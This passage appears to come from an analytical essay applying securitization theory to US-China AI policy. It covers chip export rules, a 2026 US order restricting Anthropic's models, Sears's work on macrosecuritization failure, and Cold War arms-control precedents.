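The Shenzhen meeting shows that the two leaders can still talk about AI after a severe new chip rule. It is much weaker evidence of why they did. Trump and Xi had planned to meet before the rule was announced, and China had a trade truce to protect. Crediting the pressure with the military understanding would be a mistake, because the understanding did not require China to give up anything it had publicly said it wanted to do.

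Earlier chip rules provide some company for this single case.

| US chip rule | China's response on trade | Talks in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | Xi and Biden agreed to resume climate talks |
| 17 October 2023 | Export permits for graphite, three days later | Arms control consultations, then agreement to hold AI talks |
| 2 December 2024 | Minerals ban, the next day | No comparable meeting before Biden left office |
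| 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | Trump and Xi discussed AI |

China seems to have answered chip controls mainly with trade measures and to have suspended talks only in disputes over Taiwan. Four cases are too few to be sure, and Beijing could change its practice if a chip rule did more damage. Still, on this record, an arms sale to Taiwan threatens the AI dialogue more than a chip rule does.

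The 2023 case also supports Triolo in one respect. The chip controls did not prevent the Geneva AI talks the following May, but Chinese complaints about the controls took up part of the agenda.

China could withhold cooperation again without outsiders noticing. It announced its suspensions in 2022 and 2024, and news reports on 1 December 2026 about the growing trade dispute mentioned no cancellation of the AI round planned for 27 November. But outsiders could see that a round had taken place without knowing that Chinese officials had mostly complained about rented chips and American specialists had learned nothing about Chinese safety tests.

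## How AI became a national security issue

American and Chinese officials both justify their AI policies on national security grounds, and each side accuses the other of abusing that justification. The Copenhagen School, a group of researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, developed securitization theory in the 1990s to explain how such claims win acceptance.

### From a claim to an exceptional measure

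The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver set out the central idea in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), borrowing the notion of a *speech act*, an utterance that changes something as well as describing it. For example, a registrar who pronounces a couple married changes their legal status. Wæver argued that an official who calls something a security matter also changes its status, by claiming a special right to do whatever it takes to stop it.

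In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde broke securitization into parts that researchers can look for. In the case of the Iraq War, the *speaker* was President George W. Bush, who claimed in 2002 that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were an urgent *threat*. The *referent object*, the thing in need of protection, was the American nation. The *audience* was Congress, which authorised him to use force in October 2002. The *exceptional measure* was the invasion of March 2003, which he launched without the approval of the UN Security Council.

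Buzan and his colleagues call the speaker's claim a *securitizing move*. It succeeds only if the audience accepts it. In their view, it is enough that the audience would now tolerate the exceptional measure, even if the government never carries it out. The same claim can succeed with one audience and fail with another, as Bush's did with Congress and the Security Council.

In 2025, some members of Congress tried to ban American states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, as Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The House passed the ban, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many senators objected to overriding state laws that protected children and artists, so the vote is not clear evidence of whether senators believed the claim about China.

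American officials have described Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, points out that this framing succeeds only if European companies and policymakers accept it, and that good experiences with Chinese equipment may make them resist it.

### Dangerous and securitized are different things

Congress accepted Bush's claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Governments can also treat real dangers as routine matters, as they do with road crashes, which kill more than a million people a year worldwide and are left to traffic police and engineers.

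The Copenhagen researchers deliberately set aside whether a threat is real, so saying that American officials have securitized AI does not mean they have exaggerated its dangers. Testing can show whether a model is able to break into hospital computers, but researchers have to study speeches, votes and orders to learn whether AI has become a security issue.

Some scholars think securitization theory leaves out too much. In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Rita Floyd argues that exceptional measures can be justified, but only if the threat is real. On her view, an analyst who wants to judge whether a restriction on AI models is justified has to ask what the models can do.

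### Threats and risks

Officials can also treat AI as a security matter without naming an enemy. If they worry that someone will steal a powerful American model, they could follow a *threat logic*, accusing China of trying to steal it and barring Chinese nationals from the laboratory. Or they could follow a *risk logic*, warning that any powerful model might leak and requiring every company to meet the same security standard.

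The table adapts a comparison in Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on earlier research into climate policy.

| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | Someone or something is about to cause direct harm | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | A subject that government can manage |
| The aim | Defend against the threat | Improve governance and resilience | Balance it against other goods |
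| What it justifies | Secrecy and exceptional measures | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |

Risk logic is attractive for the United States and China because a government can ask a rival to adopt the same precautions it takes, but can hardly ask for the rival's help in defending against that rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour risk logic partly for this reason, though they warn that it can make insecurity seem permanent and encourage constant surveillance. It is also less dramatic, so leaders may find it harder to get money or attention for it.

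### What American speakers have said

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American speech acts about AI, including government documents, statements by scientists and think tanks, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

"Security" was the most frequent of the main codes, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. The two logics are clearer in how the codes were combined. "Regulation" appeared 66 times with "risk" but only seven times with "threat" and once with "adversary", while "militarization" appeared 18 times with "adversary".

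The sharpest contrast is between two government documents. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe AI, 20.3% of the codings were "regulation" and 1.6% were "militarization". In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3% were "regulation" and 10.7% were "militarization". The researchers counted 696 references to China in the commission's report and classed it as threat logic, while they classed the order as risk logic. Most of the scientists' statements described AI as a danger to humanity as a whole, and two of the 25 speech acts followed neither security logic.

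The researchers think that an institution's job shapes its language. This is plausible, but the effect of the job is hard to separate from the effect of the subject the institution was asked to cover. For example, a commission on national security is bound to discuss adversaries. The researchers also noticed that threat logic was more common in documents from Trump's first term and risk logic in those from Biden's, but they had too few documents to be confident.

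The sample comes from a search of government websites for documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. Counts from it can therefore show how officials talk about AI when they discuss its dangers, but not how often they treat AI as a security matter overall. The sample also contains little about whether audiences were persuaded.

A policy's language may also not match the legal power it relies on. Biden's order described AI in terms of risk, but it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report on their most powerful models. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that aviation and pharmaceutical companies routinely face similar reporting duties. Whether the duty was exceptional therefore depends on whether one considers the requirement itself or the law used to impose it.

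### Security and stability in China

The standard account of how AI became a security issue in China is Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021). Zeng argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's long-standing anxiety about falling behind in technology and the leadership's concern for its own survival in power made this easier, and competition with the United States reinforced it.

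The audience in this account has a different role from the one Congress had in 2002. China's leaders do not need a vote to act, but they need provincial officials to spend money on AI and companies to follow national priorities. By calling AI vital to security, they tell these officials and companies that it comes first. This stretches the Copenhagen account somewhat, because the leadership also mobilises officials for goals such as reducing poverty, and it is unclear what makes the measures for AI exceptional.

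Zeng warns that the strategy could undermine Beijing's aims for AI. For example, when Chinese leaders describe AI as a source of national power, foreign governments have more reason to keep their technology away from Chinese companies.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the United States, China and the European Union from 2023 to 2025. They recorded which words appeared together within a sliding 15-word window more often than chance would predict. On their scale, 0 means that two words appeared together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they always did. They used a separate measure to identify the most influential terms, meaning those with strong links to other well-connected terms.

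| | Words closest to "safety" | Most influential terms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | health (0.52), security (0.32) | conformity assessment, notified body |
| United States | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | education, employment, finance |
| China | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | generated content, labelling |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China mean different things by the same words. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as part of the country's infrastructure, which the state must keep stable. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and think technical adjustments cannot overcome it.

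The Chinese result is partly due to vocabulary. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so any search for it will return both meanings. Chinese officials may still distinguish between the two in practice.

The American result rests on very little text. Guo and Zhang's figures place "robustness" in only 15 windows. If the window moved one word at a time, it would count a single use of the word 15 times, so the American link between safety and robustness may come from one sentence. By the same calculation, the Chinese link with stability comes from about nine uses of the word, and the European link with health from about 65. The American texts also include Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, so they are a poor guide to policy in 2026.

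Even if the three governments mean different things by safety, the conclusion goes too far. Xi and Biden's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did not depend on a shared idea of AI safety. The difference would matter more for the new incident channel. Beijing might count a chatbot that spreads a politically damaging rumour as a safety incident, while Washington would probably mean cyberattacks. The two could avoid this confusion by listing the events that count.

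### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government went from warning about AI to taking an exceptional measure in a few days. The warnings began with Anthropic, which had said that its Mythos model was good at hacking and had kept it from wide release. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for checking advanced models. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) explained that such models were dangerous because they could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks with little human help.

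Trump had been ambivalent about federal vetting. Less than two weeks before he signed the order, he postponed a signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken the American lead, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reports that the order assigned classified testing to the National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, and created a period for government review before release. The order is closer to risk logic because it relies on testing rather than on keeping models from an enemy.

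On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new model with extra safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected customers. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a well-known figure claimed on X the next day to have defeated Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about the models with senior officials that week, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

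On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Stanciuc explains that sorting users by nationality on a shared online service was impractical, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

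Reporters who saw the letter described Lutnick's reasoning differently. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, from Bloomberg, said he only cited laws on military intelligence use and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts could be accurate if he named the feared users without explaining what the models would newly enable them to do. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also complained that the letter lacked specific details.

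An export control expert told Reuters that the order was the Commerce Department's first use of a power Congress gave it in 2018 to control emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that the 2018 law applied, because customers use these models remotely and export rules do not normally cover remote access. The order also shut out citizens of allied countries. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who supports export controls on advanced AI, called it "not well thought-out".

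Lutnick's main audience is harder to identify because no official made a public case before he sent the letter. He had to convince colleagues in the administration, and he needed Anthropic to comply, which it did while disputing the danger. The company said the reported flaw exposed only minor software vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The claim failed to persuade the outside audience of cybersecurity executives and experts, more than 80 of whom signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

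The government reversed the order in two stages. In the last full week of June it let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. According to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

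This was only partly a return to ordinary politics. The ban on foreigners ended, but Anthropic remained under closer supervision than before. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI had accepted a similar request to release GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners" at first. OpenAI, evidently concerned that such oversight might last, said it "should not become the long-term default".

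### Whether "super intelligence" is a securitizing move

Trump's preferred name for AI, "Super Intelligence," sounds more alarming. Technical writers who use the term often warn that humans could lose control of a superintelligent machine, so their readers might take a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to be a response to a threat to human survival.

Trump did not present the new name as a security matter, since his complaint that "artificial" sounds fake is about prestige. Renaming AI does not by itself identify a threat or call for exceptional measures, so it does not meet the Copenhagen School's definition of a securitizing move. His reluctance to add guardrails would also be odd if he were trying to persuade people of a threat to their survival.

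A later official who wanted emergency powers over AI companies might still find it easier to ask for control of "super intelligence" than of software that writes emails. The name could also have the opposite effect, because people who hear it applied to ordinary chatbots may stop associating it with danger.

Beijing's reaction is weak evidence either way. Chinese officials declined to adopt Trump's vocabulary but still agreed to the dialogue, so they do not seem to have rejected the idea that AI can be dangerous.

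### Whether the words change anything

The main criticism of the Copenhagen account is that it overstates the role of speech. In *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), the political scientist Thierry Balzacq argued that some threats exist whatever anyone says about them, and that whether a claim persuades people depends on the speaker's power and on how well the claim fits the circumstances they see around them.

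A sceptic could argue that officials' security language simply follows from rivalry. AI can strengthen armies and economies, so the United States and China would compete over it even if their leaders never mentioned security. Abiri adds a domestic motive, arguing that companies and politicians use national security language to avoid regulation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" while advising it on AI policy.

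The disagreement matters for the talks. If security language helps cause restrictions, the two governments could make agreement easier by describing AI as a shared risk, but if the language only reflects their rivalry, changing it would do little.

The June order gives the sceptics some support. Lutnick restricted the models citing national security, and when he lifted the restrictions he said the approval would strengthen "America's leadership in AI". Critics of the ban had argued that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Concern about China could justify both the ban and its removal, so it cannot by itself explain why Lutnick imposed the ban and then lifted it.

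The available law may also have shaped the claim. The executive order of 2 June was voluntary, so it could not force Anthropic to withdraw a model. Export law could, but it deals with foreigners. An official who wanted to stop a model quickly because its safeguards had failed would have had good reason to describe the danger as foreign. That would explain why the export order covered British and Canadian researchers, who were an unlikely source of danger. No official has said this, so it is only an inference, but it fits Balzacq's later work, which pays more attention to the policy tools governments use.

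Rivalry does not explain everything either. It was just as strong on 9 June, when the government let Anthropic release Fable 5, as it was three days later. The claim about Fable's safeguards and the complaints from technology leaders came between those dates. Relations between the company and the administration were also bad. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

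### Evidence that could settle it

The government restricted Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 on sale. If independent testers confirmed that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, danger alone could not explain the different treatment. What officials said and heard about Anthropic, or the earlier dispute, would then be a better explanation. Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 can find them is not enough evidence, because the company wanted its models back online.

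Internal records would be even better evidence, because they could show whether undecided officials changed their minds after someone described the models as a gift to Chinese military intelligence, or whether officials had already decided and wrote the justification afterwards. Anthropic has sued over the Pentagon's label, and such lawsuits sometimes make government documents public, but any documents from this one would concern the label more than the June order.

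Researchers could also run experiments that offer congressional staff the same licensing rule with different justifications, one about China and one about accidents, and compare support. This would measure how much the justification affects support, but it would not show that an official like Lutnick needed their support. In June he acted without asking for it in public.

In 2026 the two governments softened their language while their rivalry continued. If phrases such as "strategic stability" strongly shaped policy, American restrictions should have eased after May, but the Commerce Department tightened its chip rule in November. This supports the sceptics' view, although summit slogans may matter less than the arguments officials use when they write export rules, and those arguments were still about security.

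## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

When an official calls AI a security matter, the referent object (the thing to be protected) is usually the nation. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations*, studied security claims made on behalf of something larger, such as the free world or all of humanity. They called this process *macrosecuritization*, which works like any other securitization except that the audience includes foreign governments.

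In the Cold War, each superpower claimed that the other threatened an entire way of life, and smaller countries organised their security around that claim. France and Germany had fought three wars since 1870, yet France and West Germany put their rivalry aside to face the Soviet Union. If Washington and Beijing both came to believe that AI threatened humanity, their rivalry might become secondary in the same way.

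Humanity has no rival group to fear, though, which makes it a difficult referent object. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde noted in 1998 that security claims work best for groups such as nations, because rivalry with another group strengthens the feeling of "us".

### How the referent object changes the remedy

An official who sees AI as a threat to the survival of the United States is likely to seek superiority and deterrence, while one who sees it as a threat to human survival is likely to seek mutual restraint. If a company trains a model that can break into hospital computers, for example, the first official will try to keep it away from China and make sure that American companies build the next one first. The second will care much less about where the company is based, and will want both governments to stop any company from releasing such a model.

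People who agree on whether to protect the nation or humanity can still disagree about how. Supporters of nuclear deterrence say it protects everyone by preventing another world war. *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* (2025) describes deterrence and disarmament as opposite answers to the question of survival. Fear for humanity can also produce modest policies. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of how people talk about nuclear weapons and military AI, found that visions of catastrophe are increasingly used to support managing risks and stopping the spread of the technology rather than disarmament or bans. Stopping the spread of a technology without banning it suits governments that already have it.

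### Sears on why great powers fail

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argued in *Existential Security* (2020) for a security policy that puts humanity's survival first. In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, he asked why governments so rarely adopt one. A memorial post, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reprints the thesis abstract.

There is no world government to act for humanity, so Sears thought that the great powers collectively decide whether a threat to humanity gets an exceptional response. He described two competing accounts of each threat. *Humanity securitization* presents it as a danger to everyone, while *national securitization* presents it as part of a struggle with a rival. When the national account prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the common danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

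According to Sears, the outcome depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence advocates of each account have at home, and what leaders personally believe about the threats. These conditions look poor for AI in 2026. The American lead is only months long and could change quickly, officials who favour export controls are very influential, and Trump is reluctant to add guardrails.

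The thesis examines three cases in detail (atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014) and seven others more briefly. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a Cambridge researcher (Belfield, 2023), lists most of the verdicts. The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for them, which is how much the great powers would have had to give up.

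| Threat or proposal | Sears's verdict | What the great powers would have had to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Success | Nothing they already had |
| Biological weapons | Success | Weapons that Nixon thought had little military use |
| Nuclear winter | Success | Part of a very large arsenal |
| Ozone hole | At least a partial success | Chemicals that industry could replace |
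| International control of atomic energy | Failure | The American monopoly and the Soviet chance to end it |
| Ban on nuclear weapons | Failure | Their nuclear deterrent |
| Global warming, climate emergency, biodiversity loss | Failure | Cheap fuel and the use of land |
| AI | Failure | A technology both rivals see as a source of power |

In most of the successes, the great powers gave up little. Perhaps leaders talk about humanity when a concession is small and about the nation when it is large, in which case the language by itself doesn't explain the outcomes. Sears could reply that leaders' beliefs affect how much they value a weapon. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he thought them nearly useless, while the Soviet leadership thought them valuable enough to keep developing in secret.

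That secret programme is also why Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention belongs among the successes. He suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of great powers agreeing. In 1972, the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. Their reason for this serious mutual restraint was deterrence, which fits poorly with a theory that associates national security with rivalry.

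Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) judge success more strictly than Sears. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, they say that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. What counts as success depends partly on whether a researcher expects governments to reduce a danger or remove it.

Sears counts a macrosecuritization as a failure when states' response is not enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. If a researcher then takes the weak response as proof that the national account won, the theory becomes impossible to refute. A fair test would establish what leaders believed before looking at what they did.

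### The attempt to control atomic energy

Historians know a good deal about what leaders believed about the atomic bomb. In November 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In March 1946, an American committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries would keep only safe activities, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Any national uranium mine would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose.

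President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He had added two conditions to the plan. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning and destroying all bombs before setting up controls. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two atomic bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

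Sears's emphasis on leaders' beliefs fits this history well. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on his work, examines why governments adopted the bomb and then kept it. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm. In August 1945, before the diplomacy began, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb.

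The Baruch Plan might have failed even if both leaders had feared for humanity. It would have left the United States as the only country with atomic bombs for years, and any Soviet leader would have had reason to reject that. An American president would also have had good reason to doubt promises from a country as closed as the Soviet Union. Baruch's speech is evidence that appeals to humanity were not enough, but it does not prove that national security language was the obstacle.

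Deciding who acts first would be easier with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because neither the United States nor China has a monopoly. They could both begin testing models, or hold back a dangerous one, on the same day. But checking whether the other side had done so would be harder than finding a uranium mine.

### How the bomb became permanent

The 2026 article gives two reasons why nuclear weapons still exist. One is the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. When a technology is new, people know too little to agree on how dangerous it is, and by the time the danger is clear, too much depends on the technology for anyone to give it up easily. In 1946 only one country had the bomb, but people disagreed about its importance. By the time most people accepted that nuclear war could destroy civilization, armies and alliances relied on nuclear weapons.

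The article's other reason is the "tragedy of the uncommons", the neglect of rare but enormous disasters. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, a president would face a risk of about 4% during a four-year term, while the risk over a century would be about 63%. The president would enjoy the benefits of deterrence immediately and leave most of the risk to successors. Each successor would face the same choice and might reasonably decide to keep relying on deterrence.

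Surveys suggest that the public reasons a little like this. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war would probably kill them, but few name it as one of their country's biggest problems. Some think it belongs to the distant future, and some think they can do nothing about it. In Copenhagen terms, they accept that the threat exists but don't demand exceptional measures against it.

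AI may follow the same path. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a *state risk*, which lasts as long as a dangerous situation does, from a *transition risk*, which people face once and then leave behind. People who worry about superintelligence often see it as a transition risk, because solving the problem of controlling it would end the danger. The 2026 article suggests that keeping AI under control might instead be a long effort, more like curing all diseases than curing polio, and that a solution might not last. Each new model would then add a small risk and bring a large profit, and neither Washington nor Beijing would see an obvious moment to stop.

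By this argument, the two governments should agree on limits early, before their economies and armies depend on the systems they want to limit. However, they are also least likely to agree at that stage that the danger is real.

### From an essay to a government's policy

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI might soon outperform human researchers. He wanted the US government to take over the most advanced AI work in a program like the Manhattan Project. He wrote that superintelligence was a matter of national security and that the United States "must win".

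One critic applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's essay, which uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to a danger that AI poses to humanity. The critic argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to cause the race he predicted, since officials who believed him would start racing whether or not China was close behind. The critic also argued that secrecy would sideline safety researchers, as it had the atomic scientists who wanted international control. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in AI development in a few words, but the critic thought one might be feasible if building such systems required a huge government project.

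The word counts are good evidence of what Aschenbrenner wanted to protect. Concluding that the essay made cooperation less likely would also require evidence that officials adopted its view, that this changed policy, and that the new policy hindered an agreement.

The timing makes the first of these steps doubtful, because officials already saw AI as part of a contest before Aschenbrenner's essay. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its report, full of references to China, in 2021, and the American chip controls began in October 2022. On 19 November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that could match or surpass people. The essay might have influenced this recommendation, but the commission's members could have reached the same conclusion themselves.

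The last step is weaker still. Three days before that recommendation, Xi and Biden made their joint statement on nuclear weapons, even though national security thinking about AI was already strong in both capitals.

Part of Aschenbrenner's argument even gives national security officials a reason to negotiate. He thought superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If China's leaders believed the United States was about to build it, they might consider attacking first. His critic pointed out that both governments could prefer giving up the technology to risking a war over it. They would be doing so to preserve deterrence, so neither would need to put humanity before the nation.

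### Agreements made for national security

The best-known early agreements between the superpowers came out of national security policy. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

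President John F. Kennedy did appeal to humanity. In a speech that June announcing new test ban talks, he reminded Americans that "we all breathe the same air". Many parents were also worried about radioactive fallout in milk. But Kennedy needed the support of the military and the Senate too, so he promised to continue testing underground, keep the weapons laboratories strong and stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, a result he could hardly have achieved by telling senators to put humanity ahead of the United States.

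The Biden–Xi statement of 16 November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons was also in each country's interest. No president wants a machine to start a war without a human decision, and each country is safer if humans control the other's missiles too. Neither side had to trust the other's intentions to agree to it.

National security officials also control what such agreements cover, including missiles and the satellites that can monitor a rival, and leaders listen to them. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how little a treaty can achieve without these officials' support. Its supporters based their case on the suffering that nuclear weapons would cause people everywhere, and 122 countries voted for it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

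Lewis-Jones (2025) notes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that national security and the security of humanity are often intertwined, and that failing to protect humanity would defeat the central aim of national security, which is survival. Even a leader who cares only about their own country has reason to avoid a nuclear war.

But agreements made for national security have tended to make the competition safer without ending it. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty than before it, and the combined American and Soviet stockpiles had roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. The 2024 statement did not limit the use of AI in weapons, apart from the decision to launch a nuclear strike. If AI follows this pattern, the two governments can probably agree on an incident channel and on human control of weapons. They are much less likely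 to agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and none of their agreements so far includes one.

### Whether a crisis has to come first

McGuire credits the Cuban Missile Crisis with making the 1963 agreements possible. The hotline is his best example. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded, so both governments knew what was wrong and how to fix it.

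The test ban owed less to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Negotiations had begun in 1958, and both sides had stopped testing for almost three years while they talked. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin that helped to end the restraint the Cuban crisis helped to restore a year later. In 1959, the superpowers had also signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned military bases in Antarctica and allowed inspections. McGuire could fairly reply that this was an easy concession, since neither had weapons there.

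Later agreements don't support a general rule either. No comparable crisis immediately preceded the Biological Weapons Convention or the Biden–Xi statement. A crisis probably matters most when an agreement requires leaders to give up something they want, because the crisis changes what they think they would lose by refusing.

Whether a crisis leads rivals to cooperate also depends on the kind of crisis. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev feared the same war, and each could see the other's fear. An AI accident might harm only one country, and its leaders might suspect an attack. The alarm over Anthropic's models in June 2026 led Washington to shut out foreigners rather than consult Beijing. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July came before the agreement on an incident channel, but the two governments had already decided in May to hold talks, so it may have influenced what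 they discussed without being the reason they met.

Waiting for a crisis would be bad policy even if McGuire were right about the effects of one, because the next crisis could be the disaster that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

### Who speaks for humanity

Putting humanity first also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears in *Existential security* by asking who would define humanity and decide how to protect it. They warn that a powerful group could present its own interests as everyone's, and that existential security could become the work of a "global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. Such an elite would be unelected and hard for outsiders to overrule.

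Hobson and Corry also doubt that security follows a different logic when it protects humanity instead of a nation. Ideas about security developed around sovereign states, which claim emergency powers and divide "us" from "them". Extending those ideas to the whole planet might carry over the same practices. Their example is Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, which holds that some future technology might let a few people destroy civilization. Bostrom discussed constant worldwide surveillance as one way to prevent this.

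If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep powerful models away from everybody else, they could say they were protecting humanity from terrorists, and that might well be true. The deal would also protect their own companies from competitors in Europe or India.

Such an arrangement once worked against China. Kennedy's government hoped that the test ban would hinder China's nuclear programme. Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud by countries that wanted to keep their nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

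The objection is a good reason to give other countries a say, but a weak argument against the two governments acting together. Their countries have most of the advanced AI, so an agreement between them would reduce the danger to people who had no part in it. India, for example, would be safer if the United States and China had an incident channel, especially if they passed on warnings.

### What China says it is protecting

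Chinese leaders often speak on behalf of humanity. They present China as building a "community of a shared future for humankind", and Xi has said that no country can solve a global problem alone. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori examines how Chinese official discourse has treated the Cold War, nuclear weapons, climate change and terrorism, and whether newer proposals such as the Global Security Initiative invoke a threat to humanity.

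Vuori argues that such language gives China *ontological security*, a stable sense of what kind of country it is, while its position among the major powers changes. Its leaders can keep describing it as a country with its own moral values as it becomes much more powerful. Vuori also treats a state's claim to speak for everyone as a bid for major power status, because it pressures other governments to respond. This is close to Hobson and Corry's worry, with Beijing making the claim.

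At home, Chinese leaders put the nation and the Party first. In his report to the 2022 Party congress, Xi called the people's security the ultimate goal of national security and political security its fundamental task. Political security means, above all, keeping the Party in power. Zeng's account of Chinese AI policy is consistent with this. The referent object in Chinese discourse therefore depends a good deal on the audience, as it did in Kennedy's speeches on the test ban.

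China's Global AI Governance Initiative says that governing AI bears on the future of humanity. American negotiators could treat this claim as sincere and ask for matching commitments, such as prompt warnings to any country that a Chinese AI system has harmed. Beijing would probably find such a commitment easy to accept in general. It would be harder to keep if the facts embarrassed the Party, because political security would favour silence even though concern for humanity would favour a quick report.

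## When chips are both a security matter and a bargaining item

American officials have described advanced AI chips as a matter of national security since 2022. Since 2025 they have also let companies sell some of these chips to China in return for a share of the revenue and possibly for minerals. In issue-linkage theory, a chip licence is a concession like any other, and a government should trade it for something worth more. Securitization theory suggests that such a trade is harder once people accept that a product threatens the nation's survival, because the official who makes it seems to be selling the nation's safety, however good the terms.

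### How a security label changes the bargain

In the earlier chips-for-safety example, the United States gained 5 from China's safety commitment and lost 6, including the added danger, if it licensed the full quantity of chips. China lost 3 by making the commitment and gained 6 from the full quantity. Licensing between one-half and five-sixths of that quantity left both better off.

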